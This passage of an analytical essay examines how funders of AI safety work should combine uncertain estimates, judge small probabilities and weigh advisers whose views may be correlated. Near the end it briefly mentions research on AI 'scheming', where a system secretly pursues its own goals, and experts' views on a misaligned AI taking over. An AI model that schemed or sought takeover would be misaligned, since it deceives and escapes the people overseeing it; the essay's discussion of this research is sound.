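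Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that a single dissenting distribution can turn a clear preference into no preference. He proposed degrees of preference instead. One of his measures compares two actions by dividing the difference between the midpoints of their expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. A project worth between −1 and +99 has a midpoint of 49 and a half-width of 50, so it scores 0.98 against doing nothing. The control grant, which ranges from −10 to +5, scores −0.33. DiGiovanni's rule treats both as incomparable with doing nothing, which seems to discard useful information. However, one judge doubted that anyone could say where such ranges end, and the score is sensitive to the endpoints. If the project's worst value were −99 instead of −1, its score would fall to zero.

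Another prizewinning essay defended "bracketing", which means basing a decision only on the consequences one isn't clueless about. In this version, one leaves out the people whose prospects are unclear, and an act is preferable if it is better for someone who remains and worse for none of them. A judge was pessimistic about using it in practice, because giving to a malaria charity seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

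Aldred (2026) reports in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays. The judges gave the winner $2,500 but did not award a further prize of up to $50,000, because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton (Tremlett 2026, *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*). DiGiovanni credits Clifton with key points in the argument, and Mogensen wrote the paper on maximal cluelessness, so all three had done much to develop the view that the entrants were attacking. Their decision is therefore better evidence that the view's supporters remain unpersuaded than that the critiques fail.

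### Whether safety research at least beats not thinking ahead

An older exchange on the same forum concerned a more modest claim. One participant felt clueless about nearly all AI safety work, partly because research that prevents one disaster might make a worse one more likely. Another compared the situation to two equally skilled teams with an hour to prepare for a complicated board game. One team studies the rulebook, and the other throws it away and watches television. He would bet on the first team, even though neither has any feedback yet and the first team's plans may turn out to be bad. He thought most safety research should likewise do better in expectation than not thinking ahead.

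The comparison works well for private thinking, but the teams know what counts as winning, and their preparation doesn't help anyone else. A safety researcher who publishes her results may help companies build more powerful systems, or draw attention away from dangers she would consider worse. The worried participant accepted that unpublished research seems mostly harmless apart from the time it takes, but he denied that it must be good in expectation. He thought published work could be good, bad or ambiguous if the researcher's views differed enough from those of others in the field.

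His opponent suggested that some publications help on some plausible views and do no harm on any, while others help on some views and do harm on others. His example of a harmless one was a study of what happens if a cosmic ray or a programmer's slip reverses an AI's goal. DiGiovanni's rule could support such a publication if publishing it were better than not publishing it under every reasonable distribution. The two still disagreed about how common harmless research is. The optimist put most technical safety work in that group and thought that governance projects might more often help on some views and do harm on others, while the other expected almost all current work to involve a trade-off unless detailed examination showed otherwise.

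## When limiting the weight of one argument gets the sign right or wrong

When a funder combines numerical estimates from several perspectives, the sign of the result can depend on how she combines them. Suppose she is deciding whether to fund the release of a tool that inspects AI models. She has four estimates of the release's value, based on a cost-effectiveness analysis, the team's record, expert opinion and a comparison with similar tools. Each is +1 unit of good with a standard error of 1, meaning that it is typically off by about one unit. A fifth estimate, based on an argument that developers would use the tool to build a dangerous system, is −1,000.

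### Three rules for combining five perspectives

The simplest rule gives each perspective one vote. The result is four to one for releasing the tool, and it would be the same if the fifth estimate were −2 or −1,000,000,000. This rule is stricter than Karnofsky's weight limit, which lets larger stakes count for more, up to a maximum.

The second rule is to divide each estimate by its variance (the square of its standard error), so that an estimate with twice the error gets a quarter of the weight. If the fifth estimate has a standard error of s, the result is:

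combined value = (4 × 1 − 1,000/s²) ÷ (4 + 1/s²)

The combined value is negative only if s is below about 15.8. With a standard error of 10 it is −1.5 and she should refuse, while with a standard error of 100 it is +0.97 and she should pay. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky 2014), the technical supplement to the GiveWell post, uses this rule for the simplest case, in which all the errors are normally distributed. A few months later, Colin Rust pointed out in a comment on the post that the errors needn't be normal. As long as they are uncorrelated and have finite variances, the rule gives the weighted average with the smallest variance.

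The third rule treats the perspectives as rival hypotheses. Either the four are right and the release is worth +1, or the fifth is right and it is worth −1,000. If the fifth has a probability p of being right, then:

expected value = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000

This is negative if p is more than 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

The last two rules differ because they describe different kinds of doubt. Inverse-variance weighting treats the perspectives as complementary readings of one quantity, like five thermometers in a room. Each is a little wrong, and the truth is probably near the most precise readings. The rival-hypotheses rule assumes that exactly one account is true, so the value is either +1 or −1,000. A funder could believe both that the fifth estimate has a standard error of 100 and that the argument behind it has a 1% chance of being sound. She would then get +0.97 from inverse-variance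 weighting and −9.01 from the rival-hypotheses rule.

In the comments on the GiveWell post, Beckstead asked why Karnofsky had not used the third rule, which seemed to him the normal way to handle uncertainty between models. Karnofsky agreed that it would be correct for mutually exclusive models. But he thought people making real decisions more often have several overlapping ways of looking at one problem, and that his formula made better use of what they know about the reliability of each. Cotton-Barratt thought neither assumption could be right. He argued that none of our models describes the world with complete accuracy, so it can't be that exactly one is true, but that radical disagreement between confident models is not just noise either.

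His second point applies to the tool if the fifth estimate has a standard error of 10. The perspectives then disagree by 1,001 units, about 100 times the gap expected from their stated errors. None of them supports the combined value of −1.5, so she should find out why they disagree before relying on that value.

With a standard error of 1,000, the fifth estimate's disagreement with the others is unremarkable, and it has almost no effect on the combined estimate. But this depends on the errors of the other four, because the fifth determines the sign whenever its standard error is less than 15.8 times theirs. If all four left out what developers would do with the tool, their true standard errors might be 100 rather than 1, and the fifth would determine the sign with any standard error below about 1,580. The formula's assumption that their errors are uncorrelated would also be false, since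 all four left out the same thing. A funder who limits the weight of a strange argument because it is uncertain should therefore check how uncertain the ordinary ones are.

### Larger claims and larger errors

Inverse-variance weighting does not by itself limit a huge claim. It does so only if the claim's error grows with its size, as these variations on the fifth estimate show:

| Fifth estimate | Its standard error | Combined value |
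|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 10 | −1.5 |
| −1,000,000 | 10 | −2,493 |
| −1,000,000 | 316 | −1.5 |
| −1,000,000 | 10,000 | +1.0 |

If the claim becomes 1,000 times larger and its error stays the same, the claim outweighs everything else. Its influence stays constant only if the error grows with the square root of the claim, which here means the error becomes about 32 times larger. If the error grows in proportion to the claim, the claim loses influence as it gets larger, and the funder releases the tool.

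Errors in speculative estimates often grow in proportion to the estimates, because people get those estimates by multiplying guesses together. Someone who multiplies a guess by a million future lives multiplies its error by a million too. The formula will therefore usually limit the influence of the kind of argument Karnofsky worries about, but it can limit it too much. Suppose the funder learns that the dangerous system would harm 1,000 times as many people as she had thought, and she is as unsure as before in percentage terms. The formula then gives the warning about a thousandth of its previous influence. Karnofsky's informal rule would give the larger claim no extra weight, but it wouldn't reduce the warning's influence.

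This also explains why Beckstead's estimates of 1,000 and 10,000 combine to only about 1,089. Each error is 1% of its estimate, so the larger estimate gets a hundredth of the smaller one's weight only because it is larger. Beckstead thought the larger estimate should dominate, since it implies that the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. He also objected that the result depends too much on which model has which error. If the two models swap errors, the result becomes about 9,911. Under the rival-hypotheses rule, with equal probabilities, it is 5,500 in both cases.

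Karnofsky replied that the result seems wrong because the two distributions hardly overlap, which is a strange case, and that he could defend the result at greater length. But a funder faces this case when one confident argument contradicts everything else she believes, and that is when she most needs a reliable rule.

Inverse-variance weighting works better when the estimates are close together. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) discusses a programme in Kenya that provides chlorine where people collect water. A reanalysis estimated that the programme reduces mortality by about 8% based on direct evidence and 3.5% based on indirect evidence. Inverse-variance weighting gave 4.6%, with three-quarters of the weight on the indirect evidence because it was less uncertain. GiveWell had started from a direct estimate of 6.1% and capped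 it at 5.6%, the largest reduction it considered plausible.

If the direct evidence had suggested a 60% reduction, GiveWell's cap would still give an estimate of 5.6%, but inverse-variance weighting with the same standard errors would give about 17.6%. An implausible study would have tripled the estimated benefit. A cap protects against a large claim with an understated error, but someone has to choose the cap, and if it is too low, no amount of good evidence can raise the estimate above it.

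### What the technical supplement shows

Karnofsky (2014), in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, applies his framework to the case of Alice, who is considering investing $1,000 in her friend Bob's smartphone operating system. She has three models of what the investment is worth. In the first, she guesses that Bob has a 1 in 10,000 chance of building a company worth $20 billion. This would make her investment worth $20,000 in expectation, but she could imagine that figure being anywhere from $20 to $20 million. The second model, based on the average returns of similar investors, gives $1,454. The third, based on the opinions of two friends who have heard Bob's pitch, gives $500.

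Jacob Steinhardt, who designed the distributions and did the calculations, combined the three by taking their geometric mean. At each value, he multiplied the three probability densities and took the cube root, then rescaled the curve so the total probability was one. The combined distribution had a median of $960. Karnofsky then considered two changes to the first model. Making it far more optimistic, with a mean of $10^50, but also far more uncertain, reduced the combined median slightly. Making it more robust, with an 80% probability that the investment is worth at least $10,000, raised the combined median to $6,569. He concluded that a model's robustness matters more than the value it gives.

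These are all the medians and means that Karnofsky posted in the comments on the GiveWell post:

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (Bob's chance of success) | $22,545 | $156,373,660,163 |
| Model 2 (similar investors) | $1,456 | $2,463 |
| Model 3 (friends' opinions) | $512 | $2,495 |
| All three combined | $961 | $5,289 |
| Combined, with model 1 wilder and more uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
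| Combined, with model 1 more robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Cotton-Barratt thought the wilder model had doubled the mean, probably because of the order in which Karnofsky listed the two models. In the worked example, the wilder model comes first and the more robust one second, but in his comment Karnofsky called the robust case the "first alternative" and the wilder one the "second". Anyone who matched them by position would pair the lower median of $896 with the doubled mean of $11,674. The medians in the worked example show that the doubled mean belongs to the robust case.

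The posted figures also do not match the distributions Karnofsky describes. His formulas give medians of about $1,135 for the second model and $62 for the third, instead of $1,456 and $512. The exact mean of the first model is about $460 trillion, roughly 3,000 times the posted figure. Steinhardt's program may have used different settings or a limited range of values. The comparison between the wilder model and the original probably still holds, because the original already ranged from $20 to $20 million and so had little influence to lose. But this also makes the comparison an easy test of a weight limit.

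More importantly, whether Alice should invest depends on whether she uses the median or the mean. She would pay $1,000 for something with a median value of $961 and a mean value of $5,289. In Karnofsky's framework, the distribution represents what the expected value might be if Alice improved her models. To maximise expected value she should use the mean, and by that measure she should invest even on the model based on her sceptical friends. Karnofsky says in his disclaimer that he used medians because extremely fat-tailed distributions, in which very large values remain fairly likely, produce unrealistically high means. That may well be true of Bob's company. But because the sign changes with the choice of median or mean, the example can't show that limiting the wild model's influence gets the sign right.

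Cotton-Barratt's objection to the geometric mean is more damaging to the claim that a sufficiently uncertain model has no influence. If a funder combines a density with a completely flat one, multiplying them leaves the first unchanged, but taking their geometric mean gives its square root, which has a fatter tail and can have a much higher mean. An argument that contains no information could therefore raise the estimated value enormously. For a density that falls with the square of the value, the square root falls so slowly that the area under it is infinite, and no rescaling can turn it into a probability distribution. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues also state that this kind of pooling works only if the result can be rescaled.

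Steinhardt accepted the point. He and Karnofsky had originally multiplied the densities and forgotten to revise the paragraph when they changed the method. Karnofsky thought the geometric mean still preserved most of the properties he cared about, but accepted that in some cases it would not. He said the formal model was a way of showing how he thinks and was poorly suited to making actual decisions.

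### Being right 99% of the time

Wiblin conjectures that cluster thinking improves the median outcome but may worsen the average. This is correct for the inspection tool if the fifth perspective has a 1% chance of being right. A funder who gives each perspective one vote releases the tool. She then has a 99% chance of gaining one unit and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so the expected value is 0.99 − 10, or −9.01. Releasing the tool is therefore an error of commission, although it will almost always look correct afterwards.

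But if the fifth perspective has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, the expected value is about +0.90. A funder who always follows the largest number would still refuse, which would be an error of omission. If all the signs are reversed, each funder makes the other's error. Suppose four perspectives put a strange project at −1 and a fifth puts it at +1,000. If the fifth has a 1% chance of being right, the project is worth +9.01, but the funder who votes will pass it over. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the project is worth −0.90, but the funder who follows the largest number will back it.

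Limiting the weight of one argument therefore gets the sign right when the argument's probability is below the threshold and wrong when it is above. Even if the funder can't tell whether the probability is above or below the threshold, her choice is justified in only one of those cases. Releasing the tool makes sense only if the fifth perspective has less than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being right.

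She could average over her uncertainty. If the true probability is either 1% or 1 in 10,000, and she gives the higher figure more than about a 9% chance, the expected value is negative and she should refuse. Karnofsky objects to a similar line of reasoning. Someone asked whether a donation will save 10^50 lives may feel too unsure to give a probability below one in a million. At that probability, the donation saves 10^44 lives in expectation, so they go from confusion to near certainty that it is overwhelmingly valuable. He adds that nobody can be this generous to every far-fetched claim, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims can't add up to more than 100%. If a funder gave a 0.1% chance to each of 2,000 incompatible disasters, the total would be 200%.

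This is a good reason to think most far-fetched claims deserve tiny probabilities, but it doesn't identify the exceptions. Karnofsky would pay $1 for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but he would refuse to pay a stranger who merely claims to offer one. So if engineers had tested 10,000 similar tools and 100 had led to disaster, he would presumably refuse to release this one. He and Wiblin disagree about what to do when the 1% is a guess.

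### Telling small probabilities apart

Much depends, then, on whether people can distinguish 1% from 1 in 10,000. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she considers 1% likely happen about 1% of the time. According to *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), forecasters have proved useful for events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%, but forecasting is not necessarily suited to rare disasters. Some people might implicitly give such a disaster a probability of 1 in 10 million, and others 1 in 10.

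The usual scores for forecasts barely penalise errors about very small probabilities. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For events that happen 1% of the time, a forecaster who always says 1% gets an average score of 0.0099, and one who always says 0.01% gets 0.0100. These scores are almost identical, yet a funder who relied on the second forecaster would release the tool and lose nine units in expectation. Forecasts of quantities, such as rainfall, have a related problem. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) explains that a forecast can be calibrated in the ordinary sense but unreliable about extremes, and cites a proof that no proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest forecasts) can distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong about the extremes.

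*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyses 588 million trades on Polymarket, where people bet on future events by buying contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If prices matched the true probabilities, buyers would break even on average. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when each contract counted equally, so unlikely events happened a little less often than prices implied. The loss was 19.3% when each dollar counted equally, although the margin of error included zero. When related contracts were grouped by event and each event counted equally, buyers gained 4.1%.

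These errors are small compared with a factor of 100. If the first loss applied evenly, a contract that costs 5 cents would pay out about 4.7% of the time. But the study grouped all contracts below 10 cents together, so a large relative error at a tenth of a cent could go unnoticed among the contracts at 5 or 9 cents. Buyers of unlikely outcomes also lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but gained in sports, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) similarly warns that combining subjects can hide large differences in calibration. A good record of forecasting elections may not mean good forecasts of how developers will use a tool.

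When people misjudge small probabilities, they often set them too high. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a study of more than 20,000 horse races in which bettors exaggerated the chances of horses that were unlikely to win. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes research suggesting that forecasters avoid probabilities near 0 and 1, partly because there is more room to err towards the middle. If the right figure is 0.1%, a guess can be too low by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but it can easily be too high by several points. If the funder's 1% is a guess of this kind, the right figure may well be below the threshold, and a weight limit would correct her mistake. But this applies only to dangers she has been asked about, because she gives no probability at all to one that nobody has raised.

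The way people are asked for forecasts can also affect their answers. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on existential risks, commented under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that low-probability forecasting "is very little studied". In a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of probabilities had changed the answers by a surprising amount. The employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts, who had mostly thought about the questions before, and on forecasters with strong records, who are more used to probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists finding and validating better ways to elicit low probabilities among the institute's aims. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report that response scales with finer distinctions can help make geopolitical forecasts more accurate,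 which is encouraging, but forecasters who can tell 60% from 65% may not be able to tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

With enough comparable cases, anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk. If 1% of tools like this one caused a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster in 300 releases would be about 95%. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, it would be only 3%. Insurers have records like this for house fires, but nobody has them for AI tools that might help build a dangerous system. Higher stakes also require more precise estimates. For a claimed loss of 1,000 units, the funder has to know whether the probability is above or below about 1 in 1,000, and for a claimed loss of a million, whether it is above or below 1 in a million. Karnofsky's limit is therefore most defensible for the largest claims, because people are least able to estimate the probabilities that would justify acting on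 them, but mistakes about these claims would also do the most harm.

Even a perfect probability might not be enough to get the sign right. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), part of a dispute about forecasting pandemics and wars, argues that the error in a probability can be small while the error in the quantity at stake is infinite. If the harm from the dangerous system could be 100,000 units instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 100,000. A funder who correctly put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 but assumed the smaller harm would still get the sign wrong.

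She can sometimes do better by breaking the probability into parts she can investigate. Suppose she finds that developers adopted 10 of the last 100 inspection tools, and engineers estimate that one adoption in ten would speed up a dangerous project. If one such project in ten would cause the disaster, the chance is 1 in 1,000, almost exactly at the threshold. The first figure comes from a record and the second from people with relevant experience, but the third is still a guess. She should release the tool if the third figure should be 1 in 100, but not if it should be 1 in 2.

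## Whether a community's perspectives are independent enough to aggregate

Weighing many perspectives helps only if their errors differ. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes the favourable case. Suppose a funder asks 11 advisers whether a campaign would do good, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 advisers, it will be right about 98% of the time. But if each adviser has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 11 will be right about 25% of the time, and a larger group will do worse. The benefit therefore depends on advisers judging independently and being right more often than not. It is hard to check whether advisers on AI interventions meet the second condition, because few interventions have had results that everyone accepts.

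### Advisers who have never met

Independence requires more than people not influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret can still make the same errors because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot room. If one person who relied on shared evidence is wrong, that evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others who relied on it are more likely to be wrong too.

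*Doing EA Better* is an anonymous essay by about ten effective altruists, who write that they each reached most of their criticisms of the movement independently, before discovering that others shared them. But they belonged to the same movement, mostly worked on existential risk, and had watched the same institutions for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between ten people with unrelated experience. It is still evidence, since people may notice the same fault because it is real.

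Suppose a common cause, misleading evidence, affects a quarter of questions. Each adviser is right 30% of the time on these and 70% of the time on the rest, which is still 60% overall, as in Condorcet's case. A majority vote of 11 advisers is then right about 71% of the time, slightly less than the 75% it would reach if their errors were independent. But a majority vote of 1,000 is right only about 75% of the time, because it gets nearly every question with misleading evidence wrong.

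In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a theorem about votes that depend on one another, related to one Krishna Ladha published in 1993. They conclude that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. In Condorcet's theorem, a big enough crowd makes up for poor individual judgement, so educating its members hardly matters. Dietrich and Spiekermann find a limit to how accurate a crowd can become by growing, and better education and deliberation can raise that limit.

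The larger danger is overconfidence. The table shows how often the majority view is right, depending on how many of the 11 advisers share it.

| Advisers who agree | If they are independent | If a quarter of questions are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 11 | 77% | 71% |
| 9 of 11 | 94% | 75% |
| 11 of 11 | 99% | 75% |

A funder who assumes independence will treat a unanimous verdict as almost certain when it has a one in four chance of being wrong. A unanimous verdict can even be less reliable than a split one. Suppose one question in five is misleading, and each of eleven advisers is right 20% of the time on misleading questions and 70% of the time on the rest. A unanimous verdict is then right about 48% of the time, and a 7–4 verdict about 83% of the time. The unanimous verdict does worse because misleading evidence sways more advisers here than good evidence does, a condition that may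 be rare.

A theorist can restore independence by considering each kind of question separately. Among misleading questions, for instance, one adviser's error gives no further evidence about whether the others are wrong. But advisers are usually wrong on those questions, so they fail Condorcet's other condition, competence, which requires each adviser to be more likely right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. A funder with one decision to make needs to know whether her case is one of the misleading ones, and she can't learn that by counting her advisers' votes.

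### Correlation and shared bias

For numerical estimates, the correlation r measures how far errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If n estimates are equally accurate and each pair has the same correlation, averaging them removes as much random error as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten estimates with a correlation (r) of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a hundred estimates are worth about nine.

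A shared bias is a different problem. Suppose a campaign's true value is −2 units, and each adviser's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4. A funder averages the estimates and pays for the campaign if the result is positive. Her chance of making this error of commission depends on how the advisers' errors arise:

| Advisers' errors | One adviser | Ten advisers |
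|---|---|---|
| Independent, no shared bias | 31% | 6% |
| Correlation of 0.5, no shared bias | 31% | 25% |
| Independent apart from a shared bias of +4 | 69% | 94% |

Ten advisers are only slightly better than one when their errors are correlated. They are much worse than one when they share a bias towards campaigns, because averaging removes the random errors that would sometimes have led to the right answer. If the advisers were biased against campaigns instead, consulting more of them would also produce errors of omission.

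Disagreement among the advisers would not reveal the bias, since their estimates would be just as spread out around +2 as around −2. Disagreement also doesn't show that their errors are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, ten advisers' estimates are still about 71% as spread out as independent ones would be, but together they are worth fewer than two independent estimates.

### Counting the same model twice

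In a June 2014 comment on the GiveWell post, Cotton-Barratt asked what happens when someone adds a slight variation of a model already in the set. Suppose model A gives a grant a value of +6 and model B gives it −8, for an average of −1. A colleague then changes a minor assumption in model A, and the new version also gives +6. The average rises to about +1.3, which reverses the funder's verdict although she has learned almost nothing. Cotton-Barratt suggested splitting A's credence between the two versions or, better, tracking how independent the models are.

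Karnofsky agreed that independence should be tracked, and accepted that his simplified model had assumed independence and so exaggerated how much robustness each extra model adds. In August he passed on a qualification from Steinhardt, who had designed the worked example about Alice's investment. Steinhardt's point was that multiplying the models' probability densities assumes the models are independent, while taking the geometric mean of the densities assumes they are highly dependent.

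The estimated chance of a sign error depends heavily on whether the perspectives are treated as independent. Suppose ten models each give a bell curve centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 2, so each implies a 31% chance that the true value is negative. Multiplying the curves, which treats them as independent, reduces that chance to about 6%. Taking their geometric mean leaves it at 31%, the same as using one model. A funder whose advisers are only partly independent would want an estimate between the two.

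Colin Rust gave a formula for such cases that October. It uses the covariance between each pair of estimates, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard errors. If V is the table of all the variances and covariances, and **1** is a column of ones, the weights that give the combined estimate the smallest variance are:

weights = V⁻¹**1** ÷ (**1**ᵀV⁻¹**1**)

When the covariances are all zero, this reduces to inverse-variance weighting. It also solves Cotton-Barratt's problem. Suppose all three models are equally precise and B is independent of the others. As the correlation between A and its variation approaches 1, their weights approach a quarter each and B's approaches a half, which brings the average back to −1.

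But the formula can also give an estimate a negative weight. For two estimates with standard errors s₁ and s₂ and covariance c, it gives:

weight on the second estimate = (s₁² − c) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2c)

This is negative whenever the covariance is greater than the first estimate's variance. Suppose a funder's first estimate is +1 with a standard error of 1. The other is a cruder version of the same analysis, which gives +5 with a standard error of 2, and the correlation is 0.8. The covariance is then 1.6, and the weights are 4/3 and −1/3:

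4/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 5 ≈ −0.33

Both estimates favour the grant, but the combined estimate is against it. This can be reasonable because the crude estimate tends to repeat the first one's error and enlarge it. If the crude estimate is far above the first, the first is probably too high as well.

However, the funder would need to know the correlation quite accurately. If it were 0.4, the combined estimate would be about +1.2. If she refused negative weights and dropped the crude version, her estimate would be +1. Cotton-Barratt had said he didn't know exactly how to handle covariance between models, and Rust's formula solves only the mathematical part of that problem, because someone still has to supply the correlations, which for a single unusual decision are mostly guesses. The formula also assumes that the estimates have no shared bias.

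### Many perspectives in one head

Even familiar perspectives can overlap. Karnofsky's example of cluster thinking without expert opinion was predicting that a baseball team will win. He counted four separate outside views: the team wins more than half its games, its opponent loses more than half, the team's starting pitcher has a winning record, and the team is playing at home. But a good pitcher helps his team win, so the team's record and the pitcher's record partly measure the same thing. Anyone could measure the overlap from past results, but this isn't possible for views about AI campaigns.

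Another commenter, Michael Miller, objected that a cluster thinker never has other perspectives, only her own beliefs about them, which may be wrong. He added that people tend to accept new information when it fits what they already believe. Karnofsky answered that by perspectives he meant different models, such as a historical pattern and an expected value calculation, not other people's opinions. That answers the objection to the definition, but the models may still not be independent, because the same person chooses the historical cases and guesses the inputs to the calculation. If she already likes the project, both are likely to support it.

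Karnofsky's post quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's view that good forecasters can often do in their heads what others would need a group to do. *Doing EA Better* argues instead that a community whose members each try to keep every viewpoint in mind is no substitute for one whose members actually differ. Tetlock has the better evidence, since he studied forecasters whose predictions could be checked against outcomes, but funders of AI work seldom get such feedback.

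### What discussion does to a group's judgement

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested one source of dependence in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions on topics such as geography and crime, and paid them for accurate answers. The students estimated each answer five times. Between rounds, some saw the average of their group's estimates, some saw every member's estimate, and some saw neither. Students who saw other people's estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but their group's average did not become noticeably more accurate. As the range of estimates narrowed, the truth was more often near its edge or outside it, which made the range less useful to an outside observer.

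Social influence can also help. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that group estimates improved when people exchanged them in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts. People whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. For example, if the right answer is 80 and two people guess 60 and 140, their average is 100. If the first person keeps her guess and the second moves halfway towards it, the average becomes 80. In networks built around one central person, the group tended to move towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

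Both experiments used questions with known answers, and the participants exchanged numbers rather than reasons. A discussion among experts could do better, because someone may point out a fact that the others have missed. The experiments still give a reason to look at who influences whom, since dependence is a greater concern in a community with a few dominant figures than in one of the same size where influence is widely spread.

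### The AI safety community's shared sources

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes an AI safety community that looks rather like the centralised network. Many of its researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, share offices and friends, and depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. The article puts Coefficient Giving's grants for work on transformative AI at more than $205 million since January 2024. It also discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. That makes the criticism somewhat more credible, since the outlet had a reason to avoid it, but readers can't tell what it might have left out.

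The $205 million shows that one funder is large, but not what share of the field's money it provides. A better measure would be the share of advisers on a particular decision who depend on the same funder. *Doing EA Better* claims that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had an almost hegemonic role in funding many areas of existential risk work. This is the judgement of insiders who disliked the arrangement, and they give no figures.

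A dominant funder can make advisers agree without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 researchers are evenly divided about a type of AI project. A funder that favours the project supports 40 of the researchers who approve of it and 10 of those who don't. Anyone who consults the funded researchers will find that 80% approve. The researchers may all be sincere and may never have spoken to each other, but their agreement mostly reflects the funder's original opinion.

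Researchers also share places to publish. Many post their work on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where new members must first win the trust of existing ones. In a 2023 post, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Avoiding those venues saves time, but if everyone in the circle accepts a mistaken assumption, their work may never reach a reader who doubts it.

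Transformer also quotes a paper on "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper raises the concern that most papers reporting scheming come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected it. If so, a funder who finds ten papers on scheming should not treat them as ten independent perspectives. The bias can also be towards optimism. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Outsiders who rely on what companies publish may all be too optimistic for that reason.

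For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When he asked about the AI safety movement's mistakes, eight said it was too insular, and four said too few people thought for themselves. Some of these four thought people were too willing to adopt the views of a few leaders such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom. One interviewee suspected that many people defer to others without realising it.

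These interviews and the Transformer article are not independent findings. Krueger and Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, are sources for both, and McLean worked at FAR.AI. Everyone McLean approached also accepted to some degree that AI is an existential risk, so the interviews include no one who rejects that view.

### How much the field disagrees

McLean found more disagreement than he had expected. Seven of the experts thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, while four thought it would be quite different. Seven broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Three thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one supported it. Safety concerns had helped to inspire OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five experts thought the existence of these companies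 was probably bad, although one interviewee thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm.

A community that deferred to a few leaders would be unlikely to give such varied answers. But McLean chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available. He also asked them to rely on their own understanding and avoid deferring to others, which is a good way to learn what they think for themselves but may make them look more independent than they are when a funder asks for advice. The counts are minimums because not every topic came up in every interview.

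Disagreement on one question is little evidence of independence on another. Experts who argue about a pause may all have learned from the same books that advanced AI is likely to seek power. One interviewee, Daniel Filan, gave an example of how a recent success can influence many people's forecasts at once. When the game-playing system AlphaGo was the exciting breakthrough, many people expected the first generally intelligent AI to resemble it. Once language models became the exciting breakthrough, people expected it to resemble those, though this later expectation has much more evidence behind it by 2026. A funder can learn more from the community's range of views on a pause than from its agreement on assumptions that people had to accept before joining.

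Some disagreement may also stay hidden. According to *Doing EA Better*, people in effective altruism can safely propose technical adjustments but fear losing funding if they challenge prominent figures or basic assumptions. The essay describes a contest for criticisms of the movement in which one entrant warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company, FTX, later collapsed. The entrant used a pseudonym for fear of damage to their career, and won nothing. One accurate warning does not show that the movement generally ignores good criticism, because the contest presumably also attracted warnings about problems that never happened. But a funder who had asked people for concerns about FTX might not have heard all the concerns they had.

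The nearest large group with a different outlook is AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers. The words most distinctive of AI ethics concerned injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition, while those of AI safety concerned catastrophic risks, technical faults and attacks on models. One author also sorted the papers by risk, based on their titles and abstracts. Concerns common to both fields included AI systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

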